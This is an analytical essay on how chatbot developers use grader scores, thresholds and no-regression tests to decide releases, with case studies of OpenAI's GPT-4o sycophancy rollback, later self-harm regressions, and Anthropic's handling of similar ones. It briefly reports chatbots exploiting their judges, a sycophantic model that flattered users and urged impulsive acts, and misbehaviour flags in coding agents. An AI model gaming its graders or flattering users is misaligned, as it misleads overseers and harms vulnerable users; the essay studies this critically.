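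Developers can also penalise a chatbot for straying too far from its original replies. In Gao's experiments, this worked no better than stopping the training early, and in Liu's it didn't stop the chatbots from exploiting their judges. But weakening the penalty for Qwen3-8B in the counselling study made the trade-off much worse, with persistence falling to 26% as attunement rose to 73%.

Someone should read a few dozen of the highest-scoring replies, regardless of the graders' results. A user would have noticed immediately that the chatbot hadn't written the essay they asked for.

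## Grader scores as release criteria

A developer who doubts a score can still have to act on it, because someone must decide whether to release the new version. A grader's score can influence that decision in three ways:

- **It blocks.** The developer doesn't release the version until it has fixed the problem.
- **It prompts review.** Someone has to read the failed conversations and decide whether they matter.
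- **It is only tracked.** The developer records the score to follow trends, and a bad result has no direct effect on the release.

In spring 2025, OpenAI's tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block launches. According to the GPT-6 Astra model card, OpenAI had added blocking alignment tests for that model by September 2026, and these applied even before most of its staff could use the model as a coding agent.

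Whether a score should block a release or prompt a review depends on how bad the failure would be and how accurate the grader is. Blocking makes sense if a clinician confirms from the transcript that the chatbot gave a suicidal user instructions for ending their life. A review is better for a small drop in an automated empathy score, because a change in the chatbot's style may have caused it.

Developers need to settle these roles before they see any results. Otherwise, they can change a blocking test to a tracked one when an important model fails it. They also need to decide in advance how many times they will run each test. If a version has a 20% chance of passing by luck and the developer counts the best of five runs, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Rerunning evaluations under different conditions to get the highest score is a known practice in the industry, according to Fortune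 (2026).

### Thresholds and no-regression tests

An absolute threshold is a fixed pass mark, such as acceptable replies in at least 95% of test conversations. A no-regression test fails a new version if it does worse than the current one. Either rule can lead the developer to release a version that should have failed or hold back one that should have passed.

Suppose the pass mark is 95% and the test has 500 conversations. A version whose true rate is 94% will pass about 20% of the time, and one whose true rate is 96% will fail about 10% of the time. Raising the pass mark makes wrongful passes rarer but wrongful failures more common. Only a larger test reduces both. With 2,000 conversations, the error rates fall to about 3% and 1%.

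No-regression tests are useful because both versions are tested on the same conversations and scored by the same grader. But a small test can seldom detect a regression, so it is easy to pass. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers new voice models for ChatGPT, reports results on difficult prompts taken from real voice conversations. The share of acceptable replies about emotional reliance fell from 0.88 for the old model to 0.82 for GPT-Live-1. OpenAI called this a slight regression and noted that it wasn't statistically significant.

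But the share of unacceptable replies rose by half, from 12% to 18%. The card doesn't state the number of prompts. With 200 prompts for each model, the margin of error would be about 7 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 13. With more than about 270 prompts for each model, a rise of 6 points would normally have been statistically significant.

Under a stricter rule, the developer would choose the largest acceptable fall in score in advance, say 2 points, and release the new version only if the data ruled out a larger one. For a score near 0.88, that takes at least 2,000 prompts per version, even if the two versions are equally good.

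The choice of prompts also affects how much improvement a grader shows. On synthetic prompts that OpenAI generated from its own policies, the emotional reliance score rose from 0.72 to 0.91, and a developer with only those prompts would have reported a large improvement. OpenAI explains that these prompts test clear, intentionally constructed risks, while real conversations are often more ambiguous and have longer histories.

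Small regressions can also add up. If five updates in a row each lower a score by 1 point, every one may pass, yet the last version scores 5 points lower than the original. Comparing each new version with a fixed older one as well as its predecessor would reveal this decline.

Blocking a release over every statistically significant fall in a score would block some versions that are no worse than the last. If a developer runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level on an unchanged version, the chance that at least one wrongly shows a change is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Repeating the failed test on new conversations is a good way to tell a real regression from a false alarm, as long as the developer reports both results.

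### What a test without failures can rule out

A perfect score doesn't mean that the chatbot never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent, randomly chosen conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

By the statistical rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in 300 conversations can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 conversations without a failure. If one of them fails, the developer needs about 47,000 in total to support the same claim.

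These numbers assume a perfect grader. If the grader detects only 80% of failures, the developer needs 30,000 / 0.8 = 37,500 conversations. A grader with a specificity of 99.9% will also wrongly flag about 30 of 30,000 acceptable conversations, so people have to read the flagged ones before anyone can say there were no failures.

A hard test set, however large, can't show how often a chatbot fails in real use. Suppose a chatbot fails in 10% of the conversations in a hard set. If conversations like these make up 1 in 1,000 real ones, they account for one failure in every 10,000 conversations. If they make up 1 in 100,000, they account for one in a million. The developer usually doesn't know how common such conversations are, especially if it picked the test cases because an earlier model had failed on them. Ordinary conversations could also produce more failures in total than the hard ones,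 because there are so many of them.

A set of hard conversations is good for comparing two chatbot versions because it produces many failures from few conversations. A thousand hard conversations with a 10% failure rate yield 100 failures. At a real-world rate of 1 in 10,000, the developer would need a million random conversations to find as many.

Developers can make pre-release tests more realistic by giving the new model recorded requests. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, using 50,319 coding tasks from its own staff. A grader flagged severe misbehaviour (level 3 or higher) in 42 of them, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model received a level 4 flag. If the tasks are a random sample, the rule of three puts the rate of level 4 flags for this kind of work below about 1 in 17,000. This estimate doesn't account for misbehaviour that the grader missed.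 The method is also harder to apply to long personal conversations, because the recorded user's replies were to a different chatbot.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known release mistake was an update to GPT-4o that had passed its tests. The company rolled it out on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, much as Tom's chatbot did. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

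The update combined fresher training data, changes to memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that seem harmless separately can together make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 1 point higher than a flattering one, and each of three new signals scores the flattering reply 0.4 points higher. Adding any one of the new signals leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.6 points, but adding all three puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.2.

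Before the launch, the update went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, including tests of behaviour | Generally good results |
| Safety evaluations | No sycophancy test that could affect the launch |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |

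The testers hadn't named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these impressions, and it launched because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late that night and on Monday began a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

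The favorable results in OpenAI's A/B tests gave little independent evidence that the update was good for users, because one of the measures, thumbs ratings, had also been a reward in training.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release. He argues that having so many numbers makes it easy to believe they cover everything and to give too little weight to what nobody measured. He rejects the theory that OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose. People who train models' behaviour at several companies told him they don't think about increasing retention.

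Lambert also asks whether the update might have made the assistant better for most purposes and bad only for personal reflection and debate. If so, the average scores were accurate, and OpenAI's mistake was to decide by averages. A separate criterion for personal advice would have dealt with this. The company admits it hadn't focused on such advice, which had become much more common over the previous year.

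When its testers felt uneasy about the update, OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days, asked them for examples and written a test based on those examples. A test of whether the model endorsed users' bad plans would probably have found the problem. Letting any hunch stop a launch, however, would hold back many good versions, and OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine.

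In response, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to doing so based on imperfect measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

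### GPT-5.1 and the moving test

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on November 12, 2025, in an Instant version for quick replies and a Thinking version that reasons for longer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) disclosed that the Instant version did worse on two tests than the October version of GPT-5 Instant. The share of acceptable replies fell from 0.944 to 0.883 on the mental health test and from 0.986 to 0.945 on the emotional reliance test. OpenAI called these regressions slight. The share of unacceptable replies more than doubled on the first test, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and nearly quadrupled on the second, from 1.4% to 5.5%.

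The company also measured replies to real users during A/B tests. The table compares each new model with its predecessor.

| | Offline test | Early online measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Instant, mental health | Worse | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Instant, emotional reliance | Worse | Worse, low confidence |
| Thinking, mental health | Better | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Thinking, emotional reliance | Worse | Better, high confidence |

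OpenAI warns that the online results have wide error bars because undesirable replies are very rare and A/B tests are relatively small. The offline tests also differ from ordinary use in that they typically consist of very long conversations in which an earlier model has already behaved badly, so they measure whether the new model can recover from the earlier model's mistakes. This could explain why the two methods disagreed about the Thinking version and emotional reliance.

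For the Instant version, however, both methods suggested that emotional reliance had got worse. The wide error bars were a poor reason for reassurance, because the uncertain result supported the offline one. OpenAI released the model, pointing out that it still did better than the one from August, and promised to investigate further. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that about a month later OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which the company said scored higher on tests of self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health.

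The November card also gives new scores for two older models that had appeared in the October addendum. The models hadn't changed, but their scores had:

| Share of acceptable replies | August GPT-5, October addendum | August GPT-5, November card | October GPT-5, October addendum | October GPT-5, November card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.251 | 0.926 | 0.944 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.688 | 0.976 | 0.986 |
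| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.893 | 0.933 | 0.893 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.858 | 0.890 | 0.943 |

The August model's emotional reliance score rose by 18 points. Chance could explain a change that large only if the test had fewer than about 60 conversations, but OpenAI had said its October tests had more than 1,000 in each area. The company had probably changed the conversations, the grader or the policy the grader applied. OpenAI had warned in October that the new tests might evolve, but it didn't specify in the November card what had changed.

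Both documents show that the October update removed about 95% of the unacceptable replies on emotional reliance and roughly 90% of those on mental health. But for users expressing an intent to harm themselves, the October addendum shows a 6-point improvement, while the November card shows none. Some of the progress OpenAI reported in October was therefore specific to that version of the test.

An absolute threshold is meaningless unless the test stays the same. With a pass mark of 0.60 for emotional reliance, the August model would have failed the October test and passed the November one. A developer can still improve a test if it runs the old and new models on both versions and sets a new pass mark before looking at the new model's score.

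### GPT-5.6 and the self-harm regression

By 2026 OpenAI had added what it calls dynamic benchmarks. A simulated user holds a long conversation with the chatbot about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm, adapting to its replies and trying to draw out bad ones. The grader judges every reply, rather than only the last one as in the standard tests, and the score is the share that comply with OpenAI's policies.

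On August 6, 2026, the company replaced ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, with GPT-5.6 Sol for paying subscribers on its Plus and Pro plans and GPT-5.6 Luna for everyone else. These were their scores:

| | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
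| Self-harm | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |

The share of Sol's replies about self-harm that were unacceptable rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, an increase OpenAI reports as statistically significant. If each conversation had ten replies and failures were independent, the share of conversations with at least one unacceptable reply would have risen from 29% to 65%.

OpenAI released the models anyway, explaining that tests with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It said it would keep monitoring after the launch and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

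There is a reasonable case for this decision. The dynamic benchmark uses hostile simulated users and situations that OpenAI chose because its models had handled them badly, so a drop there may barely affect real people. On the standard self-harm test, Sol scored 0.934, almost the same as the June model's 0.937. Both new models also did better on the dynamic benchmark than any version before June. A delay would also have kept Sol from users, and it made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult prompts, including medical ones.

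But the standard test covers only the final reply, so it can't rule out a problem that appears mid-conversation, the kind the dynamic benchmark was meant to find. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. One false alarm would be unsurprising among the document's roughly 20 safety comparisons, but Luna's score fell by nearly as much as Sol's. OpenAI mentions only Sol in its comment on the regression, although it made Luna the default for users on its Free and Go plans.

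### How much an online test can detect

The decision therefore depends largely on how informative the online test was. OpenAI had estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of messages showed signs of suicide or self-harm, or 500 in a million. Suppose the old model replied badly to 1% of these and the new one to 3%, the same threefold increase as in the offline test. This is what the developer could expect to find:

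| Messages per version | Bad replies, old model | Bad replies, new model | Chance of a statistically significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Almost none |
| 1 million | 5 | 15 | About half |
| 10 million | 50 | 150 | Almost certain |

A test with a million messages per version would miss a tripling in the rate of bad replies about half the time. Even if it found exactly 5 bad replies from each version, the result would be compatible with anything from a 70% fall in the rate to more than a tripling.

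Grader errors make the increase even harder to detect. If the grader wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 acceptable replies, it adds about 100 false alarms per million messages to each side. The developer would then compare about 105 flags with 115, and the chance of detecting the increase would drop to about 10%. Having people read the flagged replies would solve most of this problem, as long as the grader hadn't missed many bad replies.

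OpenAI has enough users to run a very large test, but the August document gives neither the size of the online test nor its margin of error. Readers therefore can't tell whether "no increase" means OpenAI ruled out a tripling or merely failed to detect one. The GPT-5.1 card at least described its online results as imprecise.

On the published evidence, OpenAI's explanation doesn't justify dismissing the offline result. The decision is also hard to reconcile with the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update, since it again gave more weight to a reassuring test with users than to a warning from another source. OpenAI's case would be much stronger if it had published an interval that excluded a serious increase, or had asked clinicians to read the failed test conversations before the launch.

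OpenAI also had an option between releasing the model and withholding it. Its GPT-5.1 card mentions sending sensitive conversations to specific safer models. In August 2026, the company could have kept the June version for conversations with signs of self-harm and used GPT-5.6 for everything else until it understood the disparity. This would have protected only the users whom the routing classifier recognised, but everyone else would have lost nothing.

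The regression could also affect later decisions, because each new model becomes the baseline for the next. OpenAI reports in its September card that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three dynamic benchmarks. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which followed later that month, performed about as well as their GPT-5.6 counterparts, with no significant differences. If those counterparts were the August versions, these two models passed by matching scores that had fallen well below June's.

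### How Anthropic handles similar regressions

Anthropic has also released models with known weaknesses in this area. Its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports some regressions in how they responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm. Anthropic says that it largely dealt with these by changing claude.ai's system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation) and that it was working on a training fix for later models.

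Anthropic explains in a post on user well-being that it normally runs its suicide and self-harm evaluations without the system prompt, to see the model's underlying tendencies. That makes regressions easier to notice, because a good system prompt can hide them. But a developer also has to test the product with the system prompt included, since this is what users get. A fix in claude.ai's system prompt doesn't protect people who use the same model through another company's app with a different prompt.

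Later results were mixed. In July, Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 in evaluations that included user well-being. In September, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. The system prompt again improved results on claude.ai.

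Both companies publish regressions and release the models anyway. Anthropic justified this by pointing to a product change it had already made, and OpenAI by pointing to online results. Anthropic's justification is easier to verify because anyone with access can run the same test conversations with and without the prompt, whereas only OpenAI can repeat its online test.

OpenAI does state numerical thresholds for some other risks. On one of its tests of biological knowledge, a score above 80% indicates a high level of capability, and GPT-6 Sol scored 79.2%. But in the Astra card's section on mental health benchmarks, OpenAI only compares the new model with the old one. It gives no minimum score and mentions no ratings by clinicians. The human check was much stronger for the October 2025 update, for which clinicians compared replies from two models.

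Thresholds don't help much once models pass every test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi criticises Anthropic for going ahead with that model's release largely on intuition after it had reached the top of its formal tests. He argues that a perfect result should either settle the question or lead the developer to build a better test. He also objects that Claude did much of the judging of Claude, which raises the risk that the grader and the model share blind spots.

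Missing details make all these documents harder to assess. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, whom Fortune interviewed about the Astra card, complained that OpenAI hadn't even stated how many items its internal hallucination benchmark contained. Without that number, readers can't tell whether a change in the score is larger than chance would produce.

### What the law requires

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, deals directly with measuring suicidal ideation. It covers companion chatbots, defined as those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. Companies may offer one only if they maintain a protocol to stop it from producing suicide or self-harm content, and the protocol must include referring users at risk to crisis services.

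From July 2027, these companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must include the number of crisis referrals they made and their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation. The law requires them to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it doesn't define these methods, set a minimum sensitivity or make a bad score block a release.

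The European Union's broader AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods and to reduce serious risks, but it doesn't set a pass mark for conversations with distressed users either.

The number of referrals in California's reports will reveal little about how well a company detects risk. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 users at risk. One company's classifier finds 900 of them and raises 100 false alarms, while the other's finds 500 and raises 500. Both companies would report 1,000 referrals, though the second missed five times as many people at risk. To tell them apart, the state would also need each classifier's sensitivity and precision, measured against clinicians' labels in an audit.
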